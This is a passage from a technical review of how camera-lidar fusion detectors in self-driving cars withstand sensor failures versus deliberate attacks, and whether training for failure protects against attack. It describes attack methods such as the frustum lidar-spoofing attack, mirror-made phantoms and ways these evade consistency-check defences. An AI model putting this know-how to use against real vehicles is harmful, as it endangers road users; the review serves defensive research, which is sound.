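The link is weaker for faults other than noise. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici trained one classifier on ten common perturbations, including noise, blur, rotation and contrast changes. This raised average retained accuracy on those perturbations from 0.85 to 0.97. Under four white-box attacks, the classifier retained between 0.01 and 0.08, almost the same as the standard classifier's 0.00 to 0.07.

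They also trained four classifiers on attacked images. Average retained accuracy on the common perturbations stayed at about 0.85, which they take as evidence that robustness to attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent. But the average stayed level because large gains on some perturbations offset large losses on others. Retained accuracy rose from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96 for noise, and by a similar amount for blur. It fell from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78 for contrast, and also fell for translation. Ford and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training helped against noise and blur but hurt performance in fog and low contrast. "Independent" is therefore too strong, because the relation between the two kinds of robustness depends on the type of fault.

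Recent work confirms that the relation with noise runs mostly in one direction. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 classifiers by various methods and tested them with random noise and attacks. The table gives their results, in per cent, for one network design on small colour images. The attack column shows results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct in mild noise (0.03) | Correct in strong noise (0.12) | Correct under attack |
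|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 46.3 |

(The noise columns count only images that the classifier got right without noise, while the attack column counts all images.)

The three classifiers score within two points of one another in mild noise, although two of them fail completely under attack. Strong noise separates them much better, as Ford and colleagues' formula would suggest. But training with noise raised the score in strong noise by 23 points and did not improve the score under attack. Adversarial training improved both scores but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

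Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, of 326 ImageNet classifiers, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They divided each classifier's accuracy under corruption and under attack by its clean accuracy, as a retained score does, and found no significant correlation between the two ratios (*p* = 0.84). When they used only models similar to those in an earlier study, the correlation was 0.65. The correlation was negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers, so the choice of models can change even its sign.

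For 19 network designs, a modern training recipe with a long schedule raised the average retained score under attack from 0.12 to 0.47 but lowered it under corruption from 0.50 to 0.06. The gain under attack may be partly an artifact of the main test, which used two fairly simple attacks. AutoAttack brought nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Still, the correlation across all 326 models was also insignificant with AutoAttack.

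*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment that varied one factor at a time. Narrowing a layer inside a vision transformer lowered its accuracy on corrupted images from 77.2% to 50.2%, while its robustness to attack stayed low throughout. Tolerance of corruption can therefore vary a lot without a matching change in robustness, although robustness here had little room to fall.

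All of these studies concern image classifiers, and none removes a sensor. Their evidence for a link with robustness to attack comes from adding noise, which samples the inputs around a normal image in every direction. Switching a camera off produces a single blank image, far from those inputs. An engineer who wanted a quick test for weakness to small digital attacks would probably learn more by adding increasing noise to the camera images until the detector loses a given object than by switching the cameras off.

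## The difference between an absent sensor and a misleading one

A blank camera image contains no evidence about what is on the road. An image of a car with an adversarial patch does contain evidence, but it points the wrong way. To compare the two, consider how much a sensor reading *r* should change the estimate that an object is present:

evidence = log [P(*r* | object) / P(*r* | no object)]

If the camera and lidar make independent errors, a detector can add up their evidence. When an object is equally likely to be present or absent beforehand, a positive total means it is more likely present. Suppose that, for a car, the lidar contributes +2 and a clear camera image contributes +1.5. A dead camera contributes 0, because a blank image is equally likely with or without a car, so the total is +2. Fog might reduce the camera's contribution to +0.2. A patch that makes the car look like empty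 road might reduce the camera's contribution to −3, so the total is −1 and the detector misses the car.

When an object is present, even a very poor sensor contributes zero or positive evidence for it on average, as long as the detector's probabilities are right for that sensor in its current condition. This no longer holds when an attacker chooses the reading. It can also fail under ordinary damage, if a network trained on clear images misinterprets damaged ones.

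A denial attack removes or degrades a sensor's information, while a deception attack makes a working sensor produce misleading data. We can use failure tests to learn about denial attacks because a network gives the same output for the same input, whether a broken cable or an attacker caused that input.

However, the test input has to match the input the attack produces. A bright light aimed at a camera produces a white image, and most missing-camera tests use a black one. An attacker can also choose when to attack, so the relevant result is whether the detector finds a particular object without the camera, not its average score.

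### Blinding, blur, dirt, forged points and patches

| Case | What the detector receives | Does a failure test help? |
|---|---|---|
| Light that blinds a camera | No evidence | Yes, if the test uses a similar white image |
| Blur caused by shaking the camera | Poor evidence | Yes, for similar blur |
| Dirt on the lens | Poor evidence | Yes, unless someone designed the pattern |
| Forged lidar points | False evidence | No |
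| Adversarial patch | False evidence | No |

Lidar attacks divide in the same way. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) distinguishes jamming, in which strong lasers saturate or blind the sensor, from spoofing, in which injected pulses create or remove objects.

Attacks that remove lidar points are harder to classify. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary mirrors to deflect a lidar's pulses. If a pulse never comes back, the lidar records empty space, so the software may treat missing data as a clear road. This resembles a benign fault in nuScenes-R, where objects return no laser points, and that test is probably a fair guide to how a detector would cope. A mirror can also create a phantom. The pulse bounces off the mirror to a real surface and returns the same way, but the lidar assumes that it travelled in a straight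 line:

measured distance = lidar to mirror + mirror to surface

The lidar therefore reports a point behind the mirror, where nothing exists. Yahia and colleagues tested this on a car running the Autoware driving system at 8 km/h, and in every successful attack the car stopped for the phantom obstacle. The lidar was working normally, so no test with missing lidar data would have revealed the problem.

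### Blur treated as an attack

*Unity is Strength?* (2024) is a benchmark that models physical sensor attacks as corruptions of recorded data. It applies five kinds of lidar attack and six kinds of camera attack to seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor ones, to test whether fusion improves robustness and how the fusion design affects it. Like the failure benchmarks, it uses fixed corruptions, which represent a blinded camera better than they represent an optimised patch.

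*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), takes a similar approach to five systems that combine cameras with radar. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate depth. The camera attacks are seven kinds of blur and an extra lens that magnifies or shrinks part of the image. An attacker could cause some of the motion blur by using sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser. The attacks don't use the networks' weights, and they affect only the front camera.

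The table gives mAP at the mildest and strongest settings for five of the eight attacks. Without an attack, RADIANT scored 0.363 and CRN 0.473.

| Attack on the front camera | RADIANT, mildest → strongest | CRN, mildest → strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.336 → 0.272 | 0.442 → 0.353 |
| Bilateral blur | 0.338 → 0.285 | 0.444 → 0.373 |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.290 → 0.272 | 0.407 → 0.354 |
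| Radial motion blur | 0.276 → 0.271 | 0.370 → 0.354 |
| Extra lens | 0.311 → 0.270 | 0.434 → 0.366 |

At the strongest setting, seven of the eight attacks left RADIANT with a score between 0.270 and 0.272, and six left CRN between 0.353 and 0.358. Different distortions probably lower each detector to about the same score because each removes nearly all useful information from the front image, while the other cameras still work.

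A comparison with nuScenes-R supports this. Both detectors kept about 75% of their mAP under the heaviest blur, and the camera-only DETR3D kept 74% when its front camera was missing. The detectors and tests differ, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a missing-camera test would have predicted the effect of heavy blur quite well.

Depth estimation degraded more. Vertical motion blur raised the average error of one system, Cam&mmWave, by 251% at the mildest setting and 412% at the strongest.

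The radar tests compare missing data directly with false data. When Zhou and colleagues removed half of the radar points, CRN's mAP fell from 0.575 to 0.566. When they instead added false points equal to half the original number, it fell to 0.537, a loss about four times as large. RADIANT lost about the same in both cases, 0.9 and 0.8 points. CRN's clean score differs from the one in the camera tests, so its radar results can't be compared with its camera results.

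They attribute the small radar losses to the networks' heavy reliance on cameras and to filters that discard radar points with no matching object in the image. The false points were not tuned to either network, so an attacker who placed them to match objects in the image might do more damage.

### When a damaged sensor is worse than none

A dirty lens should do less harm than a missing camera because it still lets some of the scene through. The nuScenes-R paper, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, reports as a surprising result that all methods did worse with dirty lenses than with missing cameras, but its scores for the fusion detectors don't support this. The table gives mAP on nuScenes.

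| Detector | Dirty lenses | Missing cameras, summary score | Worst result with one camera missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointAugmenting | 40.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| MVX-Net | 45.5 | 32.7 | 45.8 |
| TransFusion | 65.5 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| DETR3D (camera only) | 14.3 | 14.5 | 23.9 |

All three fusion detectors scored higher with dirty lenses than in the missing-camera summary. On the Waymo dataset, MVX-Net and TransFusion also scored higher with dirty lenses, but PointAugmenting scored 0.1 points lower.

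The remark makes more sense for the loss of a single camera. Dirt lowered the scores of PointAugmenting and MVX-Net slightly more than losing any one camera did, and it lowered TransFusion's score more than losing any camera except the front one. But the dirt appears to cover every lens, so this compares six damaged images with one missing image. The summary score is no better for this comparison, because it combines results from losing one camera with results from losing five.

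A fairer comparison is between dirt on the lenses and six blank images. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists both scores for six detectors. All six did better with dirt, by margins ranging from 0.9 points of mAP for MoME to 7.5 for SparseFusion. Ordinary dirt therefore seems to leave information in the images that these networks can use.

Corrupted sensor data can harm a detector more than losing the sensor. Thai and colleagues tested MoME under lidar crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up stray pulses from other lidars. MoME's mAP fell from 71.2 to 10.8, well below the 42.4 it scored with no lidar data.

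MoME should have scored about 42 if its router had sent every candidate object to the camera decoder. Perhaps the router treated the corrupted lidar as usable, much as it did in fog and snow. But crosstalk lowered the scores of the MIT BEVFusion and DeepInteraction by less than two points in published tests, so the collapse may be specific to MoME or to how Thai and colleagues applied the fault.

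Camera noise had a smaller effect of the same kind. MoME scored 62.1 and 61.6 with two types of noise, below the 63.2 it scored with every camera blank. With a third type it scored 67.2, so a noisy camera is not always worse than a blank one.

Thai and colleagues also tried to repair damaged features before the detector merges them. They added small correction modules to MoME and trained only those. Average mAP over 21 common corruptions rose from 62.2 to 63.2, but the score with no lidar fell from 42.4 to 42.1. The modules can correct features that still contain some information but can't replace absent ones.

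Deliberate attacks can widen the gap further, as Zhu and colleagues' ten-step attack did for the MIT BEVFusion. A vehicle that recognised the attack would do much better to switch its cameras off. If a monitor recognises a share *d* of the attacked frames and uses lidar alone for those, then

performance ≈ *d* × *M*(blank *I*, *L*) + (1 − *d*) × *M*(*I*′, *L*)

BEVFusion scored 58.8% with blank cameras and 7.5% under attack, so with *d* = 0.9 it would score about 54%. This figure is rough because mAP is not a simple average over frames. It shows that a missing-camera score can be relevant to deception, because it measures how well the system can perform once it has identified the misleading sensor and stopped using it.

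### Two sensors that disagree

Identifying the misleading sensor is the hard part. Suppose a camera and a lidar each report either "car" or "nothing". One simple rule for combining their reports accepts a car if either sensor reports it, and another requires both to report it.

| On the road | Fault or attack | Camera report | Lidar report | Accept either | Require both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
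| Car | None | Car | Car | Car found | Car found |
| Car | Dead camera | Nothing | Car | Car found | Car missed |
| Car | Patch hides car from camera | Nothing | Car | Car found | Car missed |
| Nothing | None | Nothing | Nothing | Clear road | Clear road |
| Nothing | Forged lidar points | Nothing | Car | Phantom car | Clear road |

The lidar detects a car and the camera detects nothing when the camera is dead, when a patch hides the car from the camera, and when an attacker forges lidar points. The car is real in the first two cases but not in the third, so no rule that uses only these two outputs can be right in all three.

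The either-sensor rule protects against the patch as well as the dead camera, because a camera that misses a car can't cancel the lidar's detection. A feature-level fusion network doesn't guarantee this, since false camera features can outweigh the lidar evidence. But under the either-sensor rule, one forged input is enough to create a phantom object, which could make a car brake hard in traffic.

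Fault-tolerance theory, which engineers use to design systems that keep working when parts fail, gives the number of sources needed. A silent fault stops a source from reporting, and a lying fault makes it report something false. Surviving one silent fault takes two sources, since one still reports. Outvoting one lying source takes three, so that two correct reports outnumber the false one. For *s* silent and *l* lying sources, the correct reports outnumber the false ones if *n* − *s* − *l* > *l*, so the number of sources *n* must satisfy

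*n* ≥ *s* + 2*l* + 1

A system that must survive one silent and one lying source at the same time therefore needs four. (Four is also the minimum for a single liar in a harder problem, where the computers that compare the reports may themselves lie to one another.)

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose each sensor independently misses 10% of real cars and reports a phantom 1% of the time.

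| Rule | Car missed, all sensors working | Car missed, one sensor dead | Phantom, all sensors working | Phantom, one input forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either of two | 1% | 10% | 2% | 100% |
| Require both of two | 19% | 100% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Require two of three | 2.8% | 19% | 0.03% | 2% |

The three-sensor vote is the only one of these rules that handles both a dead sensor and a forged input reasonably well. But this assumes that at most one source is faulty, the sources err independently, the voting software works, and each sensor can normally detect the object. If radar and lidar both return little from a distant pedestrian, they could outvote a camera that detects the pedestrian clearly.

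A third sensor also adds little if one object can mislead all three, as *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) demonstrated on a test vehicle. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks, describes a defence in which cars share their scans and look for discrepancies, though this works only when suitably equipped cars are nearby.

### Health signals and tracking

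A health signal indicates whether a sensor is working. An engineer could use it to require both sensors to agree while both are healthy, and to accept the remaining sensor's detections when the other fails. With this rule, the detector finds the car when the camera is dead and rejects a phantom that appears only in the lidar data. It still misses the car with the patch, because the camera is healthy and the rule requires it to agree. An attacker could also blind the camera and then forge lidar points, but this requires attacking both sensors.

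Some health checks are simple. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, describe four for a lidar:

- the scan has no more points than the sensor can produce
- it has at least a minimum number of points
- data packets arrive at the expected times
- when the lidar records two returns for one pulse, they come in the correct order

The minimum would catch a lidar that has stopped returning points, but malicious software inside the sensor could move points without breaking any of the four rules.

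*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies such software, therefore recommends protecting the sensor first, for example by accepting only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Its second recommendation is attestation, which verifies that the lidar is running approved code. It treats comparisons with other sensors as a secondary defence, because corrupted lidar data can look plausible. Attestation would not detect a patch, a mirror or an injected laser pulse, because none of these changes the sensor's software.

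A tracker combines detections over time, so it can keep a car on its map through a brief gap in the data and ignore a phantom that appears in a single frame. If phantoms appeared independently in 1% of frames, the chance of five in a row would be one in ten billion. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can forge a phantom in every frame, because the phantoms are then no longer independent.

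### Forged evidence that agrees with the camera

A consistency check raises an alarm when the sensors disagree, so it works well against forged data that doesn't match the other sensor. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simulated false lidar points placed without regard to the camera image. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion networks tested, even though they had no special defence. The exception was EPNet, where nearly 40% of detections were false even without an attack.

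They then designed the frustum attack, which keeps the forged points consistent with the image. One camera can't fix an object's distance, so an object seen in the image could be anywhere within a frustum, a truncated pyramid that widens away from the camera. If the attacker places forged points inside the frustum of a real car, the image still shows a car in that direction, and the network may place the car at the false distance.

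Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on four fusion and three lidar-only networks. For nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one arrangement of false points created a phantom in each network. At 35 metres, a suitable arrangement could also hide about half of the real cars from every network except EPNet. These figures count the best of many attempts on each car, so they are not comparable with the 5% above. But the attacker needed to know only the car's approximate position, and nothing about the network.

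The attack also evaded several defences designed for lidar spoofing, three of which Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt because the original code was unavailable.

- CARLO rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to pass through it. At least 99.7% of successful attacks on the fusion networks still worked.
- ShadowCatcher looks for an abnormal gap in the lidar data behind an object. Between 58% and 91% of successful attacks on the fusion networks still worked, and it wrongly rejected at least 64% of real objects.
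- SVF adds information about how the points look from the front. With one lidar-only network, 90% of attacks still worked.

They did not run a fourth defence, LIFE, which compares camera and lidar data directly. They argue it would fail because it does much of this comparison in the flat camera image, where the forged and real objects overlap. LIFE's developers had acknowledged that it misses fake points behind or very near real objects.

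A consistency check can even give the attacker a new way to hide objects. Hallyburton and colleagues added false points behind a real car, which made it look as if pulses had passed through the car, so CARLO rejected it. In simulation this worked on more than 40% of objects 50 metres away. Like the rule that requires both sensors, CARLO can reject a detection, so an attacker who can trigger the rejection can remove a real object.

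Tracking did not stop the frustum attack either. In one simulation, the attacker injected ten sets of false points over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted that the phantom object would hit the vehicle in just over a second. In another, the attacker gradually shifted the apparent position of a car ahead, so that it seemed to be pulling away when its distance had not changed. Each shift was small enough to pass the tracker's test for implausible jumps.

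The physical evidence is more limited. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points at controlled distances with real equipment, but the attacking device and the target lidar were both stationary. They altered recorded simulator data and replayed the resulting commands to show that the Baidu Apollo driving system would brake for a phantom object.

### Later defences

The frustum attack depends on the camera measuring distance poorly, so the obvious remedy is to measure distance independently. In Duke University's *WARNING*, a news article about the study, Hallyburton recommends stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two overlapping views. But he says nobody has sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the sensors' data agree or what to do when they don't.

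*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) instead tests whether an object moves as a real one would. The prototype detected more than 98% of attacks and ran at 41 frames per second. The tests used ordinary spoofing, so the result may not carry over to an attacker who moves the false points smoothly.

*What Would Trojans Do?* offers two more defences against a compromised lidar. The first monitors how much the sensors disagree, and it reduced the success of phantom attacks to below 20%. The second runs a lidar detector and a camera-only 3D detector separately, tracks the objects each one finds, and then merges the tracks. The camera supplies its own rough distance estimate, and safety-critical incidents fell below 5% across all the lidar attacks tested. The second defence achieved the best result of these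 defences because it keeps the sensors separate for longer than feature-level fusion does.

*What Would Trojans Do?* also reports that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, because the fusion system relied heavily on lidar. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' patches, but the two studies assumed different attacker capabilities. The compromised sensor in this study had no access to the network's weights and had to alter its data in real time, whereas Cheng and colleagues optimised their patches in advance with full knowledge of each model. The low incident rate is therefore not evidence that separate tracking would withstand an optimised patch.

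A check based on disagreement between sensors must allow for cases where they disagree without an attack. Yahia and colleagues give the example of a camera that misses a real obstacle in the dark while the lidar detects it. A simple check would discard the lidar detection as a phantom. They suggest slowing the vehicle until later readings resolve the conflict. This is safer than trusting either sensor outright, but false alarms would also slow the car. At ten frames per second, a check that wrongly flags one frame in a thousand would slow it about every 100 seconds.

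## Whether training for sensor failure protects against attack

Consistency checks compare the sensors from outside the detection network. Developers can also change the network itself by training it on bad sensor data. They usually train for sensor failure but not for attacks. If the training claim is right, a detector trained with missing sensors should also be harder to attack.

### What modality dropout teaches

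CMT and UniBEV use almost the same form of modality dropout. Training repeats four steps.

1. Take one frame, with its camera images, its lidar scan and the labelled boxes.
2. Keep both sensors half of the time, only the lidar a quarter of the time, and only the cameras a quarter of the time.
3. Let the network predict boxes from what remains, and compare them with the full set of labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error.

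If *I* stands for the images, *L* for the lidar data and ∅ for a missing input, the network learns to minimise

average loss = 0.5 × loss(*I*, *L*) + 0.25 × loss(∅, *L*) + 0.25 × loss(*I*, ∅)

*Cross Modal Transformer* compares CMT with and without dropout, which isolates dropout's effect on performance when a sensor is missing. The benchmarks could not do this. In *UniBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023) always removed a sensor from half of the examples but varied which one. The table gives mAP.

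| Detector and training | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, no dropout | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| CMT, either sensor removed | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| CMT, separate network for each sensor | – | 62.4 | 40.6 |
| UniBEV, only cameras removed | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |
| UniBEV, only lidar removed | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| UniBEV, either sensor removed | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| UniBEV, separate network for each sensor | – | 57.8 | 36.9 |

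Without dropout, CMT scored 13.7 points lower on lidar alone than a network trained only on lidar. Both received the same lidar data, so CMT must have learned to depend on also having images. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) reports a similar dependence in models that combine images and text. Dropout removed nearly all of the gap in CMT without lowering its score with both sensors.

But every image in this training is genuine, so the network is trained to find a car when the image is missing, and almost never when the image wrongly suggests an empty road. UniBEV, for example, fuses the camera and lidar features with a weighted average whose weights stay fixed after training. If one sensor is missing, the other gets all the weight, but when both are present, the camera features get about 41% whether the image is clean or contains a patch. Later layers might still compensate for the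 patch, but dropout doesn't train them to.

There is a reasonable argument that dropout should help a little anyway. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, study classifiers that add up the evidence from two inputs. In their model, an attacker who alters only the camera data needs a change of at least

(*c*₁ζ₁ + *c*₂ζ₂ + β) / (*c*₁τ₁)

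where 1 is the camera and 2 is the lidar. Each ζ is the margin that one sensor provides by itself, each *c* is the weight of that sensor in the decision, and β is a constant. The sensitivity τ₁ is the most that the camera's margin can change per unit of change in the image.

Dropout trains each sensor to work alone, which should raise both margins and therefore the numerator, but it does not limit τ₁. If dropout raised the numerator by a fifth and happened to double τ₁, the guaranteed distance would fall by 40%. In the guarantee derived earlier, dropout can raise *m*₀, the margin with a blank image, without limiting *B*, the most that an attack can subtract.

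Dropout could even make camera attacks easier. Yang and colleagues argue that relying heavily on one input makes attacks on that input more effective, so balancing the inputs protects the favoured one. Most fusion detectors favour the lidar. In Kim and Ghosh's linear example, moving weight from the lidar to the camera made lidar attacks less harmful but camera attacks more harmful. CMT may behave differently, since dropout reduced the number of points it lost without cameras from 20 to 9. Settling this would require attacking CMT trained both with and without dropout.

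### The missing experiment

No published attack on CMT, UniBEV or MoME appears to exist. As recently as November 2026, Cui and colleagues attacked older detectors. The developers of CMT and UniBEV tested them with missing sensors but not against attacks. Park and colleagues, who developed MoME, plan to simulate more diverse failures next. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of multimodal perception among the field's overlooked challenges.

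The experiment would not be hard, because CMT's developers have already trained the same network with and without dropout. A researcher could optimise an object patch against each version and compare the results. At about three hours per patch, optimising patches for 50 cars against both networks would take 13 days on one graphics card.

### Noise training on AVOD

The closest available evidence comes from two studies of AVOD, an older fusion detector that uses both sensors to propose candidate boxes and then refines them. Both studies used KITTI, a driving dataset with about 3,700 training frames and as many for validation.

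Kim and Ghosh trained AVOD to tolerate severe noise in one sensor. Their camera noise had a standard deviation of 191 brightness levels out of 255, and their lidar noise moved each point by about 15 centimetres along each axis. They alternated clean and noisy batches. For each noisy batch, they ran the network once with noise in the camera and once with noise in the lidar, then updated the weights using the larger of the two errors, which they call MaxSSN, for maximum single-source noise.

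They also replaced AVOD's fusion step. AVOD averages each camera channel with the corresponding lidar channel, so noise in one sensor reaches every fused channel. In their latent ensemble layer (LEL), each fused channel is a learned mixture of any channels from either sensor. A penalty pushes most of the mixing weights towards zero, so some fused channels can depend mainly on one sensor.

The table gives 3D average precision for cars at moderate difficulty. The last column is the lower of the two scores with noise in one sensor at a time.

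| Fusion step and training | Clean data | Noise in one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, clean data only | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Averaging, noise in both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Averaging, MaxSSN | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| LEL, clean data only | 67.7 | 54.0 |
| LEL, noise in both sensors at once | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| LEL, MaxSSN | 65.0 | 60.4 |

With the original averaging, MaxSSN training raised the retained score from 0.58 to 0.93. The new layer raised it from 0.58 to 0.80 without any noise in training. Kim and Ghosh describe the drop in score on clean data as minor, which is true for easy cars (0.1 points) but less true for moderate ones (5.6 points). They left attacks on deep networks to future work.

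### The same training under attack

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) then attacked AVOD through its camera images, with full knowledge of the model. To hide a vehicle, they repeatedly lowered the confidence of the highest-scoring box that the detector still reported, while keeping the change to the image small. This hid 94% of 10,920 vehicles. They also created a phantom vehicle in 89% of attempts.

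They then retrained AVOD in several ways and repeated both attacks. The fusion layer they tested is Kim and Ghosh's LEL, and they followed its original training specifications.

| Training | Vehicle hidden | Phantom created |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 89% |
| Images with fog, snow, blur and other distortions | 92% | 85% |
| MaxSSN | 87% | 81% |
| MaxSSN with LEL | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

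These results are the best available evidence on whether training for sensor failure protects against attack. MaxSSN training removed most of AVOD's performance loss under noise, yet attackers could still hide 87% of vehicles. Training on a wide range of image distortions had almost no effect on attack success. Adversarial training protected vehicles better than any training on benign faults, but most attacks still succeeded.

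The phantom result with LEL is a partial exception, because it was better than the result with adversarial training. One possible reason is that a phantom needs support from both sensors. Park and colleagues had already ruled out phantoms in places with no laser points, and fused channels that depend mainly on lidar would be harder to change through the image. But they did not test LEL with ordinary training, so the gain could come from combining LEL with MaxSSN. Both versions of MaxSSN also reduced accuracy on clean data.

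The success rates may also not reflect the full benefit of retraining. The attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change the image, only a penalty for larger changes. A retrained detector might therefore have forced the attacker to make larger, more visible changes, but the paper does not report the size of the changes for each kind of training.

In another test they paired the lidar scan from one frame with the image from another, in 360,000 combinations. AVOD still placed 91% of boxes correctly according to the lidar, so ordinary training had already taught it to disregard most mismatched images, as long as they were not optimised to fool it. Patches of random noise likewise hid no vehicles, while a single pattern optimised for use on any vehicle hid 64% of them. They did not test that pattern on the retrained detectors, so its effect on them is unknown.

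### Learning to identify the false sensor

A network can learn to discount a false input if its training includes false inputs. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a 2D detector on KITTI with three inputs: a colour image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map from a stereo camera.

They added a small network that compares the three sets of features and estimates the probability that each one is inconsistent with the other two, or that all three are consistent. Four fusion branches run in parallel. One uses all three inputs, and each of the others leaves out a different input. The detector weights the branches' outputs by the four probabilities and adds them up, so an input that looks false loses most of its influence.

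In training, they attack each input in turn, computing the attack with the current version of the whole detector, and train the small network to identify the attacked input. They keep the three feature encoders fixed and train only the fusion stage, which has about 3% of the parameters.

To test the defence, they changed every value in one input by up to 16 levels out of 256, in ten steps, again with full knowledge of the defence. The table gives average precision for cars. The last row shows detectors that never use the attacked input, which is the best result possible from identifying that input perfectly.

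| Fusion method | Clean | Image attacked | Lidar attacked | Stereo attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| LEL, trained on attacks | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Learned gates, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out training | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked input left out | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The ordinary detector was vulnerable to an attack on one input even when the other two were clean. With odd-one-out training, the detector lost only 5.5 points when the image was attacked, and the small network identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time.

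The design resembles MoME's, but MoME's router practised on absent sensors, whereas this network practised on false ones. The poor result for LEL, even after training on attacks, also suggests that its success against phantoms in AVOD may not carry over to other detectors. (It did badly on clean data too, so the adapted version may simply have trained poorly.)

Camera–lidar detectors can't easily copy this defence, because they have no third input to show which of the two is corrupted. The third input here, a stereo depth map, is computed from camera images, so a printed patch might corrupt both it and the colour image. Yang and colleagues attacked one input at a time and only digitally, so they did not test this. The method also needs inputs that share a lot of information. In a test on kitchen videos, where sight, motion and sound share less, the small network identified attacks on the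 images only 73% of the time.

### When training on one attack weakens another defence

Even training on attacks may protect only against the kind of attack used. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang and colleagues built four versions of the 2D detector YOLOv4 and tested them on 202 frames from Waymo. One version used only images, one used only lidar, an early-fusion version combined the two at the input, and a late-fusion version combined their features near the end of the network.

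On clean data, early fusion scored 0.361 and late fusion scored 0.350, compared with 0.322 for images alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. The fusion versions usually also did better when only one sensor was attacked. Their lead was largest for attacks on the whole image, which early fusion resisted much better than the image-only version did.

Wang and colleagues then tried adversarial training, using image changes of up to 2 brightness levels or lidar points moved by up to 0.3 metres. Training the early-fusion version against attacks on the whole image cut its clean score from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the detector less robust to image attacks, except very strong ones, which defeated every version. But late fusion gained some robustness to attacks on the whole image.

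Training against image attacks also lowered performance under lidar attacks, and training against lidar attacks usually lowered performance under image attacks, though by less. Part of the drop reflects lower accuracy on clean data, because the comparison uses raw scores rather than the share of its clean score that each detector retained. A detector that scores 0.200 on clean data will score poorly under any attack.

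Training against attacks on both sensors at once made early fusion slightly more robust to attacks on the whole image or the whole lidar scan, but it made every fusion version less robust to lidar attacks confined to cars. Restricting the training attacks to the area around each car generally worked better, probably because changing the whole input is a poor model of what a real attacker can do.

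Newer methods try to balance protection across the inputs. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) measures how sensitive a model is to small changes in each input and penalizes that sensitivity during training. Unlike modality dropout, this penalty targets τ.

The claim that training for sensor failure protects against attack is untested for modality dropout and doubtful for benign-failure training in general. Training AVOD on noise made it much more robust to noise but only slightly more robust to attack. This result comes from one detector with one run of each kind of training, so other detectors could gain more. Still, developers have little reason to expect dropout to replace training on attacks, and even a detector trained on attacks needs to be tested against attacks on each sensor separately.

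### Voting over random subsets

Training with missing data does lead to provable protection in one type of defence, randomised ablation. This defence makes many copies of an input, keeps a small random subset of its elements (such as pixels) in each copy and blanks the rest. A network classifies every copy, and the most common answer becomes the final classification.

Suppose an input has 1,000 elements, each copy keeps 50, and an attacker alters 10. The probability that a copy contains none of the altered elements is

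(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60

About 40% of the copies contain at least one altered element. The attack leaves the other 60% unchanged, so the network's output for them stays the same.

Let *p* be the share of copies that vote for "car" before the attack, with "no car" as the only alternative, and let *q* be the share that contain an altered element. In the worst case, the attacker turns a share *q* of the votes from "car" to "no car". "Car" still wins if

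*p* − *q* > (1 − *p*) + *q*

*p* > ½ + *q*

With *q* = 0.40, "car" needs more than 90% of the votes. The guarantee holds whichever alterations the attacker chooses, and it doesn't depend on how the network works.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, extend this to several sensors by choosing a separate number of elements to keep from each. A copy is safe only if it contains no altered element from any sensor, so the probabilities multiply:

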